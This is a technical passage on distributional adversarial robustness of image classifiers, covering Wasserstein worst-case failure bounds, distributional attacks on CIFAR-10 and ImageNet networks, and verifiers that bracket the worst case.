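The constant K often needs no separate calculation. In Euclidean distance, the difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the vector of all scores, so the constant L that Le and colleagues derive for cross-entropy is also a valid K for the margin. Anyone who has computed L for a loss certificate can divide the margins by it and apply the greedy rule to the resulting radii.

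An invented test set shows the difference this makes. It has four equally likely inputs and two labels, and the margin and the cross-entropy both have Lipschitz constant 3.

| Score margin | Certified radius | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.438 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.002 |

At order 1 and ρ = 0.05, the adversary can move the inputs a total distance of 0.2. This is just enough to make the first input fail if its true distance to failure is as small as its radius, so the worst-case failure probability is at most 25%. The average cross-entropy is 0.173 and Lρ is 0.15, so dividing their sum by log 2 gives a bound of 47% from the same scores and the same constant.

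It is hard to find a tight K. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers is quick, but as Le and colleagues note, this method ignores the data and is typically loose for deep networks. If K is ten times too large, every radius is ten times too small, and at small order-1 budgets the bound on the added failure probability can be ten times too high. K only has to be valid near the test input. If it is valid within a distance R of x, the smaller of g(x)/K and R is a certified radius.

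### Ranking classifiers by worst-case loss

The current version of the paper by Le and colleagues shows that the classifier with the lower worst-case loss can have a much higher worst-case failure probability, even when both worst cases are known exactly. Comparing worst-case losses is therefore not a reliable way to choose the classifier with the lower worst-case failure probability, even for someone who doesn't need a bound on failures.

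Their first theorem concerns losses that depend only on the true label y and the scores. It asks which of these rank every pair of classifiers in the same order as worst-case error does, for every finite test distribution and every positive budget. At any order, including p = ∞, the only ones are those of the form

loss = b_y + a × (failure indicator), with a > 0.

Here b_y is an offset that may differ between labels. Losses of this form work because transport preserves labels, so the offsets contribute the same amount to every classifier's average, and the rest is a multiple of the failure probability.

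Nothing else works, as the case of a zero budget shows. If the loss differs between two correct answers, a classifier that is barely right on every input can have a higher average loss than one that is confidently right on most inputs and wrong on a few. The loss must also be the same for all errors on a given label. Under cross-entropy, three errors that each give the true label a probability of 49% have a total loss of 2.1, while a single error that gives it 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. Finally, an error must raise the loss by the same amount for every label. If an error raises it by 1 on a cat and by 3 on a dog, a classifier with two cat errors has a lower average loss than one with a single dog error.

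For positive budgets, the proof places the test inputs far apart and keeps the scores constant in a wide neighbourhood of each. The adversary can then move little or no probability out of these neighbourhoods, so the zero-budget argument still applies.

The second theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For cross-entropy, some other common losses and any positive budget, there are two classifiers and a test distribution such that the one with the lower worst-case loss has a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100%, while the other's is zero. A version with ten labels is easy to construct:

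- All the test probability lies on one input. Classifier A is almost certain of the true label there and everywhere else, except at a single other input. There it gives the true label 49% and a wrong one 51%. This input is just far enough away that the adversary can afford to move 99.5% of the probability to it.
- Classifier B gives the true label 20% and each of the other nine about 8.9%, whatever the input.

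Classifier A has a worst-case error of 99.5%, but its worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.71. Classifier B is never wrong, and its cross-entropy is 1.61. Someone choosing by worst-case loss would pick A.

Le and colleagues illustrate both theorems with pretrained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They evaluate the worst cases over a finite set of candidate images. In one comparison, a network has both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference network under the worst shift they consider, at every order they show. In the other, they choose single images that the network with the lower worst-case cross-entropy misclassifies and the other network classifies correctly, so the errors are 100% and zero.

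The single images were hand-picked, so they show only that trained networks can disagree in this way. The first comparison is closer to how people select models, but one reversed pair is little evidence of how common reversals are.

The theorems have a similar limit because they allow every measurable scoring function, including one that changes its output at a single point, like classifier A, and one that ignores its input, like classifier B. Nobody would deploy classifier B. Requiring continuous scores would not remove the problem, since a classifier can also go from confident to barely wrong over a short distance. The theorems rule out a guarantee that loss and error always rank classifiers in the same order, but the two rankings may well agree most of the time for networks with similar training.

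The first theorem does not apply to the ramp because the ramp depends on the distance from an input to the classifier's nearest error, which the label and the scores at that input do not determine. For example, classifier A's scores at the test input are nearly perfect, but the distance to failure is barely more than the budget.

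## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers under distributional attack

The greedy rule needs distances to failure, which nobody can compute for large image classifiers. But researchers can search for failing inputs, and each one they find helps bound the worst-case failure probability from below.

Since an attack distance a(x) is never less than d(x), running the greedy rule on attack distances gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. Images for which the search finds nothing stay in place. The bound holds for any search, but a crude search makes it weak. If every attack distance were twice the true distance, the bound at budget ρ would equal the true worst case at ρ/2. For the ten test inputs at order 1 and ρ = 0.05, the bound would then be 27.5%, compared with a true worst case of 36.7%.

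Papers on attacks usually report accuracy, which is one minus the failure probability. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst shift, so lower accuracy means a better attack.

### Sharing one budget across all images

Most attacks let every image change by the same maximum amount, which corresponds to Wasserstein order ∞. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, Jiang and colleagues note that even researchers who trained networks against finite-order shifts tested them with such attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues built an attack that shares a finite-order budget across the test set, which they believe nobody had done before.

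The attack follows the gradient of a loss. Suppose that the loss on image i rises by g_i per unit of distance in its steepest direction, so that a small change of length s_i raises it by about g_i s_i. The adversary wants the largest average of g_i s_i for which the average of s_i^p is at most ρ^p. By Hölder's inequality, the best lengths are

s_i = ρ (g_i/Υ)^(q−1), where Υ = (average of g_i^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

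At order 2, q is also 2, and each image moves in proportion to its slope. With ρ = 0.1, two images with slopes 1 and 3 move by 0.045 and 0.134. At order ∞, q is 1 and every image moves by ρ. If distance is measured as the largest change to any pixel, this is the fast gradient sign method, a well-known one-step attack. The attack requires p > 1 because the formula does not apply at order 1, where the whole budget would go to the image with the largest slope.

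The full attack takes 50 smaller steps and shrinks all the changes by a common factor whenever their combined size exceeds the budget. Bai and colleagues measure that size by pairing each image with its own altered version, because finding the optimal transport plan would take too long. The distance computed this way is never smaller than the true Wasserstein distance, so the shift stays within the budget.

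They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives average accuracies. The order-∞ reference is AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

| Attack | Order | Largest pixel change, ρ = 8/255 | Euclidean distance, ρ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | ∞ | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared budget, cross-entropy | 2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
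| Shared budget, score ratio | 2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared budget, rectified score ratio | 2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

Any shift within the budget at order ∞ is also within it at order 2, so with ρ = 8/255 the average accuracy under the worst order-2 shift can't exceed 57.66%. The cross-entropy attack only reduced accuracy to 61.32%, so it missed failures that AutoAttack found under a tighter constraint.

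Attacking with cross-entropy wastes budget because the loss keeps rising after an image becomes misclassified, so the attack keeps pushing images that already count as errors. The score ratio is the true label's lead over the best other label, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Using its negative as the loss wastes budget in the same way. The rectified version of this loss is zero on every misclassified image, so the attack stops pushing those images, and accuracy drops to 45.46%.

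Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, address the same problem for the order-1 Wasserstein distance. They give each test input a single altered version, subject to a limit on the average change. This restriction can only lower the loss the adversary reaches, so the result is still a lower bound. They add an entropy term to the transport plans to discourage the attack from raising the loss on inputs that are already misclassified. Their algorithm alternates between replacing the non-convex part of the problem with a linear approximation and rescaling the plans. If it converges, the limit is a stationary point, which need not be the best attack. On synthetic data and MNIST digits, the method beat the fast gradient sign method at comparable budgets, especially small ones. The fast gradient sign method is a weak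 baseline, so the experiments don't show how the new method would compare with 50-step attacks on larger networks.

(The name "Wasserstein attack" also has another meaning. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, measure the cost of moving pixel brightness around within one picture, which makes small rotations and translations cheap. Their distance is between two images, not between two distributions of images.)

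### A fast estimate from the loss

Bai and colleagues also estimate the worst-case accuracy from the other side, without running an attack. Let V be the average loss on the test set and W the average loss on the images that the network gets wrong. For small budgets their estimate is

worst-case accuracy ≥ clean accuracy × (1 − ρΥ/(W − V)), approximately.

This takes about half a second for a batch of 100 images with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack.

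The estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, because its proof assumes that every shift within the budget changes the distribution of correctly classified images by much less than ρ. Moving every image by ρ in a harmless direction breaks this assumption. The estimate also falls linearly as ρ grows, whereas for continuous inputs with positive density at the failure boundary, the order-2 worst-case failure probability rises like ρ^(2/3), which is steeper than any straight line near zero. At order ∞ and ρ = 8/255, the estimate was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, so it was not a lower bound for them. Bai and colleagues attribute this to ρ being outside the range in which the loss grows linearly.

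### Finding failing inputs first, moving probability afterwards

Even with the rectified loss, a gradient attack uses some of its budget on images that never fail. Moving an image nine tenths of the way to the failure region uses almost as much budget as moving it all the way, but adds no errors. Le and colleagues avoid this by separating the search from the budget allocation.

Their search works on one correctly classified image at a time:

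- Pick the wrong labels with the highest scores: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.
- For each of these labels, take up to 16 steps of length ρ/4 in the direction that raises its score fastest relative to the true label's.
- At the first misclassified image, stop and repeatedly test the midpoint between the last correct image and the first wrong one. Eight halvings narrow a gap of 2/255 to about 0.00003.
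- Keep the closest misclassified image found for any of the labels.

Other attacks can also supply candidates. The researchers run each attack at budgets ρ and 4ρ, then bisect twelve times along the line from the original image to the misclassified one.

A linear program then decides how much probability to move where. Let w_iz be the probability moved from image i to candidate z, where the original image is itself a candidate. The program maximizes the total of w_iz over all misclassified candidates, subject to

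- w_iz ≥ 0, with the values for each image adding up to 1/N,
- the sum of w_iz × (distance from i to z)^p being at most ρ^p.

To maximize failures, only the nearest misclassified candidate for each image matters, and the greedy rule gives the solution with a(x) in place of d(x). The linear program also handles losses such as cross-entropy, for which the greedy rule doesn't apply.

Bai and colleagues' results for one ResNet-18 show how much the allocation matters. Its accuracy was 84.59% on clean images, and attacks at order ∞ reduced this to 79.25% at 2/255, 72.74% at 4/255 and 55.54% at 8/255. So 15.41% of the images fail without any change, a further 5.34% have a failing image within 2/255, another 6.51% within 4/255 and another 17.20% within 8/255.

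Consider an order-2 adversary with ρ = 4/255. In units of 1/255, it may use an average squared distance of 4² = 16. Moving all of those images to failure costs at most

0.0534 × 2² + 0.0651 × 4² + 0.1720 × 8² ≈ 12.3,

which is within the budget. The accuracy under the worst order-2 shift at 4/255 is therefore at most 55.54%. The gradient attack, which had the same budget and also used order 2, only got it down to 64.73%.

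| Budget ρ | Order ∞, attacks | Order 2, gradient attack | Order 2, greedy rule on the order-∞ results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.25% | 73.87% | 68.45% |
| 4/255 | 72.74% | 64.73% | 55.54% |
| 8/255 | 55.54% | 46.58% | 55.54% |

In the last row, the greedy rule does worse because it runs out of candidates after using less than a fifth of its budget, since the order-∞ attacks searched only up to 8/255. Le and colleagues search up to four times the budget to avoid this.

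At order ∞, each image has its own distance limit, so there is no shared budget to allocate. On the three ResNet-18 networks for which Le and colleagues compare the two approaches, optimizing the allocation changed the order-∞ accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. At order 2, reallocating the probability over the candidates from the gradient attack, the wider search and the bisection lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points.

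### Results for eighteen networks

Le and colleagues test ten CIFAR-10, four CIFAR-100 and four ImageNet networks, all from RobustBench, at Wasserstein orders 1, 2 and ∞. Distance is the largest change to any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. They use all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 validation images from ImageNet.

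One of the CIFAR-10 networks is the ResNet-18 from the calculation above. The table shows the accuracies with each source of candidates.

| Search | Order ∞ | Order 2 | Order 1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 58.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% | 4 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01% | 32.74% | 17.31% | 2 |
| Bai and colleagues | 62.28% | 31.42% | 18.39% | 5 |
| AutoAttack | 55.54% | 34.96% | 18.93% | 104 |
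| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 58.39% | 36.42% | 19.97% | 5 |
| Auto-PGD, score ratio | 57.58% | 40.59% | 24.80% | 5 |

The lowest accuracies found are 55.54% at order ∞, 25.19% at order 2 and 12.89% at order 1. The worst-case failure probability is therefore at least 44.46%, 74.81% and 87.11% respectively, compared with a nominal failure rate of 15.41%.

For the order-2 adversary, Le and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.71% with the gradient attack alone. Accuracy fell to 31.42% when they used that attack only as a source of candidates, and to 25.19% with their own search. The network, order and budget were the same in each case, so the lower bound on the worst-case failure probability rose from 53% to 75% only because the attack improved.

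The best search also depends on the order. AutoAttack is best at order ∞ but only fourth at order 1. The search by Le and colleagues is best at both finite orders and fifth of six at order ∞. At order ∞, a search only needs to find a failing candidate within ρ of an image, so a candidate at 7.9/255 is as good as one at 1/255. At finite orders, nearer candidates use less of the budget, and candidates well beyond ρ become useful. Bisection finds some of the nearer candidates, and adding it to the other attacks lowered average accuracy under those attacks at orders 1 and 2 by 3 to 20 points, depending on the attack and dataset.

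Averaged over the networks in each dataset, the search by Le and colleagues gives the following accuracies.

| Dataset | Networks | Clean | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | about 90% | 29.52% | 17.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | about 72% | 9.08% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 4 | about 69% | 17.71% | 8.84% |

These are the lowest averages of any search tested on all the networks, except on CIFAR-100 at order 1, where the minimum-margin attack reaches 2.43%. The CIFAR-10 averages include one undefended network, whose accuracy falls from 94.78% to zero at both finite orders. The other nine networks average 32.8% accuracy at order 2 and 20.0% at order 1.

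On ImageNet, the accuracy of the most accurate network, a large transformer called Swin-L, falls from 78.62% to 60.02% at order ∞ and to 16.41% at order 1. The accuracy of the ImageNet ResNet-18 falls from 52.92% to 25.26% at order ∞, 2.65% at order 2 and 0.00% at order 1. At order 1, failure becomes certain when the budget reaches the average distance to failure. The test images are therefore, on average, at most about 4/255 from an image that ResNet-18 misclassifies, counting the distance as zero for images it already misclassifies.

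### Failures that the search missed

The true worst-case failure probabilities may be higher than these bounds, and the table shows that they are for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. AutoAttack found failing images within 8/255 for 44.46% of the test set, while the search by Le and colleagues found them for only 41.46%. So for at least 3% of the test images, a failing image lies within 8/255, but the distance found by Le and colleagues is larger. Using the nearer failing images would leave the adversary more budget for other images, so the true order-2 accuracy must be below 25.19%. Pooling the failing images from all the searches would give a better bound than any one search.

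Missed failures can also distort comparisons between networks. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.69% ranks sixth of the ten at order ∞ but second at orders 1 and 2. It may resist finite-order shifts unusually well, but its failures may also just be harder to find. The search by Le and colleagues missed failures within 8/255 for at least 6.3% of the images on this network, compared with about 2% to 3% on the other strong networks.

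The search also stops at four times the budget. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, order-1 accuracy is 1.30% with the search's candidates and zero with the gradient attack's. This is probably because a few images have no failing candidate within the search limit of 16/255, while the gradient attack can move single images further by moving others less.

The bounds could be too pessimistic for real images. Le and colleagues define inputs as arbitrary real vectors, and their published algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Unless their code adds one, some of the failing inputs may not be valid images. The results would still hold for the problem as they define it, but the accuracies would no longer be reliable upper bounds for real images.

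Proving that no nearer failure exists requires a different kind of method, which so far has been practical only for small networks or for classifiers designed to be certified.

### The same budget at different orders

A budget of 8/255 allows larger changes to individual images at order 1 than at order ∞, so the fall from 55.54% at order ∞ to 12.89% at order 1 should not be read as the effect of one small change to the images. At order ∞, every pixel of every image can change by at most about 3% of the brightness range, which is hard to notice. At order 1, the same budget also allows a quarter of the images to change by 32/255, or an eighth of the range, if the rest stay as they are. At order 2, one image in sixteen can change that much.

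The earlier calculation for the ResNet-18 gives a fairer comparison. The attacks needed a budget of 8/255 at order ∞ to reduce its accuracy to 55.54%. The same images can be made to fail with a budget of about 3.5/255 at order 2, or about 1.7/255 at order 1. Whether an average change of 1.7/255 is more plausible than a change of 8/255 to every image depends on where the classifier will be used, and none of these experiments measured a real shift.

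Le and colleagues report only one budget for each dataset. A curve over many budgets would be more useful and would require almost no extra computation. The search takes nearly all the computing time, and once the attack distances are known, the greedy rule gives the bound for every smaller budget in a single pass.

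## A small digit classifier with verified distances: bracketing the worst case

Attack distances give only a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. An upper bound requires a proof that no failing input lies within some radius of each test image. In *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (2017, later retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*), Carlini, Katz and colleagues produced such proofs for a small classifier of MNIST digits and compared the proved distances with those from an attack.

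### Finding a distance with yes-or-no questions

A verifier takes a network, an input x with its true label, and a radius t, and tries to determine whether any failing input lies within distance t of x. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds such an input or proves that none exists, while an incomplete verifier may stop without an answer.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish complete from incomplete verifiers by how they treat the set of scores that the network can produce from inputs within the radius. A complete verifier works with exactly this set, while an incomplete one works with a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, x is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that answer.

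Repeated questions narrow down d(x) by bisection. Start with r = 0 and let a be the distance of any known failing input, for example one from an attack. Then repeat these steps until a − r is small enough:

- Ask the verifier about the midpoint, t = (r + a)/2.
- If it finds a failing input, lower a to that input's distance, which is at most t.
- If it proves that there is none, raise r to t.

Each answer at least halves the gap, and r ≤ d(x) ≤ a holds throughout. With an initial attack distance of 0.042, six answers are enough to find d(x) to within 0.001.

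A timeout gives no information about t, so r and a remain valid and unchanged. The same is true when an incomplete verifier gives no answer. In either case, the analyst can stop or try a smaller radius, which is usually easier to verify. An incomplete verifier can often raise r but may never lower a on its own, so the analyst also needs an attack to supply a.

### Ten digits and nine wrong labels

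Carlini and colleagues' network has three hidden layers of 24 ReLU units each, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%. They also trained a second version on attacked images. For each of ten MNIST test images and each of the nine wrong labels, they searched for the nearest input that the network gives that label. They did this for both networks and for two measures of distance, the largest change to any pixel and the sum of all pixel changes, which makes 360 searches. They started each search from the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative gradient method, and bisected the distance to within 0.001 using Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks.

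The averages in the table cover only the searches that finished.

| Training | Distance measure | Finished | Attack distance | Verified distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest pixel change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | Sum of changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| On attacked images | Largest pixel change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
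| On attacked images | Sum of changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The paper gives no running times, but the sum of changes was clearly the harder measure to use. Reluplex needs an extra ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels to represent the sum, and the initial distances are larger, so each search takes more steps. The 34.9% in the second row comes from only six searches, too few to draw much from.

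Without that row, the attack's distances were fairly close to the true ones on average. If an attack overestimated every distance by 13%, meaning the true distances were about 11.6% shorter, the lower bound for the ten invented test inputs at order 1 and ρ = 0.05 would be 34.7% instead of the true 36.7%. But the errors were uneven. Many true distances were 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's, and for one image of a 9 they were 21% to 47% shorter, depending on the wrong label. For most of those labels, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest failing input and then settled in a worse local minimum.

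When a search timed out, Carlini and colleagues recorded the lowest a it had reached. Their averages over all 90 searches therefore mix true distances with attack distances and understate how far the attack was from the optimum. They also did not report r, which is needed for an upper bound on the worst case.

These averages imply that the searches that timed out had a larger mean attack distance than the finished ones in all four rows. For the ordinary network and the largest pixel change, the mean was 0.042 for the finished searches and about 0.078 for the others. This is convenient because the worst case depends on the inputs nearest to failure, but ten images provide only weak evidence of the pattern.

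Each search concerns one wrong label, and d(x) is the smallest of the nine distances, so not all nine searches have to finish. If the nearest failing input for one label is at distance 0.03, proving that the other eight labels have none within 0.03 is enough to show that d(x) = 0.03.

Training on attacked images usually moved the failures further away. Among the 35 searches that finished on both networks when distance was measured by the largest pixel change, the average verified distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of the 35, the distance fell, by 12.8% on average.

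### Exact distances from an integer program

Tjeng and colleagues find d(x) without bisection. They write the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The only difficulty is the ReLU unit, y = max(v, 0). If v is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, a switch s that is either 0 or 1 represents the unit exactly:

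y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ us, y ≤ v − l(1 − s).

With s = 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0. With s = 1, the first and last force y to equal v. The solver then minimizes the distance from x, subject to some wrong label having the highest score.

In the worst case, the solver has to try both values of every switch, and the number of combinations doubles with each switch. But a unit whose input can't change sign within the radius needs no switch. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLU units, an average of only 121 had inputs that could change sign when each pixel of an MNIST image changed by up to 0.1, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 such units and took 136 seconds. Smaller radii are easier to verify because they leave fewer switches. The method found minimum distances a hundred to a thousand times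 faster than Reluplex.

It also found that on small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best radius certified by an incomplete verifier was less than half the true distance, measured by the largest pixel change. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares certified radii with attack distances on ten MNIST images. The attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii, except on networks trained for that kind of certificate, where the ratio was below 1.5. For the ten invented inputs, the upper bound at ρ = 0.05 would be 50% if every certified radius were half the true distance, and 71% if every radius were a fifth of it.

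In most of their experiments, Tjeng and colleagues check only whether an image has a failure within one fixed radius. The share of images that do is the worst-case failure probability at order ∞, with ρ equal to the radius.

| Network | Radius | Clean error | Gradient attack | Verifier, at least | Verifier, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
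| MNIST, convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |

The first two rows are separately trained networks. The verifier settled all 10,000 test images for both, so the worst case is known exactly. Verifying the first took about ten hours on eight processors. At radius 0.4, the attack missed failures for almost 10% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues found that most of the missed failures were close to the edge of the permitted radius. At finite orders, it therefore makes sense to run the attack at a radius well beyond the distance cutoff, so that failures near the cutoff are not at the edge of the search.

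In the third row, the gap between the two bounds is exactly the 16.45% of images on which the solver reached its 20-minute limit. An older incomplete verifier had certified 372 of those images, and using those certificates too would lower the upper bound to about 27.1%.

### Larger distances give a lower worst case

Both bounds rest on the fact that the worst-case failure probability can't rise when distances to failure grow. By the dual formula from the insurer's case, it is the smallest value over λ ≥ 0 of

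λρ^p + E[(1 − λd(X)^p)⁺].

Replacing d(x) with a function that is at least as large at every x can't increase the term in brackets for any fixed λ, so it can't increase the whole expression or its smallest value over λ. At order ∞ the worst case is P(d(X) ≤ ρ), which also can't increase when distances grow.

Write V(d) for the worst case computed from the distances d. Since r(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ a(x) for every input,

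V(a) ≤ V(d) ≤ V(r).

The proof depends only on how the numbers compare, so r and a don't have to be the distances to any actual region, and each input's bounds can come from a different method. An input with no certificate gets r = 0, which counts it as already failing in the upper bound. An input with no known failure gets a = ∞ and stays in place in the lower bound.

### A bracket for the ten test inputs

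Suppose that verification and attacks gave these bounds for the ten invented inputs.

| Input | Certified radius r | True distance d | Attack distance a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.6 or more | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.9 or more |

At p = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the adversary can move inputs a total distance of 0.5. Under the certified radii, moving inputs 2, 3 and 4 to failure takes 0.35, and the remaining 0.15 is enough to move half of input 5's probability mass. Counting input 1, that makes 4.5 failures out of ten, so the worst case is at most 45%. Under the attack distances, moving inputs 2 and 3 takes 0.37, and the remaining 0.13 moves 37% of input 4's mass, so the worst case is at least 33.7%. The true value, 36.7%, lies between these bounds, which can be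 computed without knowing the true distances.

### Where to spend verification time

More verification would narrow the bracket, though verifying some inputs would narrow it much more than verifying others. The next table shows the bracket after we find the exact distance from a single input to failure and leave the other bounds unchanged.

| Input with exact distance | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width in percentage points |
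|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 45% | 11.3 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 43.3% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 35.1% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 34.3% | 41.7% | 7.3 |
| 5 | 33.7% | 43.8% | 10.0 |
| Any of 6 to 10 | 33.7% | 45% | 11.3 |

Exact distances for inputs 2, 3 and 4 are together enough to make the upper and lower bounds equal, because these inputs use up the budget and input 5 is already certified to 0.3.

At order 1, raising a certified radius by δ lowers the upper bound by δ/(Nt), where t is the cutoff for the certified radii, provided the radius stays below t and t does not change. Here N = 10 and t = 0.3, so raising the radius of input 3 by 0.1 lowers the bound by 3.3 percentage points. Below the cutoff, the effect of uncertainty in a distance therefore depends only on the size of that uncertainty. At order 2, the bound depends on the squared radius, so an error of a given size matters about three times as much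 at distance 0.3 as at 0.1. At order ∞, the bound depends only on whether each distance exceeds ρ, which can be checked with one query per input.

The true cutoff is unknown in advance, but the attack distances and certified radii give an upper limit on it. We take the inputs in order of increasing attack distance and add up their certified radii until the total reaches Nρ. The attack distance of the last input added is the limit, T. Every input counted has a failure within T, and moving them all to failure takes a total distance of at least Nρ, so the adversary never needs to move an input whose nearest failure is farther than T. In the example, the certified radii of inputs 2 to 5 add up to 0.65, the first total above 0.5, so T = 0.45. Inputs 6 to 10 have certified radii above 0.45 and need no further work.

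For a large test set, a good plan is to check every image once for a failure within a radius likely to exceed the cutoff, and to bisect only where a failure is found. For example, Tjeng and colleagues' first MNIST network misclassifies 1.89% of the images, and a further 2.49% (249 images) have a failure within 0.1. For order 1 and ρ = 0.001, this puts the worst case between 2.9% and 5.4%. The lower end assumes that the 249 images are all at distance 0.1, and the upper end that they are almost at the boundary. If their average distance is at least about 0.04, moving them uses the whole budget, and the exact distances of the other images don't matter. Bisecting for only these 249 images would take seven more checks each to locate their distances to within 0.001. At 3.5 seconds per check, this would take under two hours, although checks on images close to failure may take longer than average.

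*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a similar search, between 0 and 16/255, to choose a radius for each test problem. The search raises the radius if the verifier proves the image safe and lowers it if the verifier finds a failure.

### Verification in 2026

The best current verifiers use a method called branch and bound. They first compute quick linear bounds on what each unit can output. If these don't settle the question, they split the problem according to whether an undecided unit is on or off, and compute tighter bounds for each part. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) adds an optimization step that searches for failing inputs during the splitting. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this search gave markedly tighter bounds than a standard gradient attack.

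An annual competition tests such tools on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from 11 teams, up from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 92%.

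Those shares depend heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. On CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 80% within 100 seconds each. Its developers had proposed those problems and removed the images that a quick method could certify. On small vision transformers with a radius of 1/255, it solved 61.5%. It solved all 18 problems on the largest network, which had 138 million parameters, but some of these allowed only one pixel to change.

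Results on whole test sets are more useful for bracketing the worst case. For one benchmark, the competition's organizers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six convolutional networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The shares of images that were certified or timed out imply these brackets on the worst-case failure probability at order ∞, for a budget equal to the radius.

| Images and radius | Network | Clean error | Worst case, at least | Worst case, at most |
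|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 16.5% | 27.4% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 14.6% | 25.4% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 42.8% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 42.3% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 58.8% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 58.1% | 67.6% | 71.7% |

At 8/255 the brackets are only 1.3 percentage points wide, but at 2/255 the brackets for the two networks overlap too much to tell which has the lower worst case. All six networks were trained to be easy to certify, and the narrow brackets at 8/255 come from networks that misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images, compared with only 15% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from the attack experiments.

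Verifying a network at a single radius determines its worst-case failure probability for order ∞ at one budget. Finite orders require the distribution of distances from inputs to failure, which Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimate in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They found that complete verification took a lot of computation on some networks for CIFAR images and German traffic signs, which limited the precision of their distributions. For most networks trained on attacked images, the distances did not follow a log-normal distribution, so a log-normal curve fitted to the finished searches would estimate the missing distances poorly.

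Other measures of distance have their own verifiers. *FocusBranch* (2026) measures distance as the number of pixels that change, by any amount. It verified 99.8% of its candidate problems when three pixels could change and 86.6% when five could, usually with a time limit of half an hour. These distances are whole numbers, so bisection needs only a few calls to the verifier.

An upper bound on the worst case is valid only if the verifier's proofs are correct. Anyone can check a failing input by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to notice. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore trains 26 networks with 206 hidden failing inputs that are hard to find with attacks. It exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

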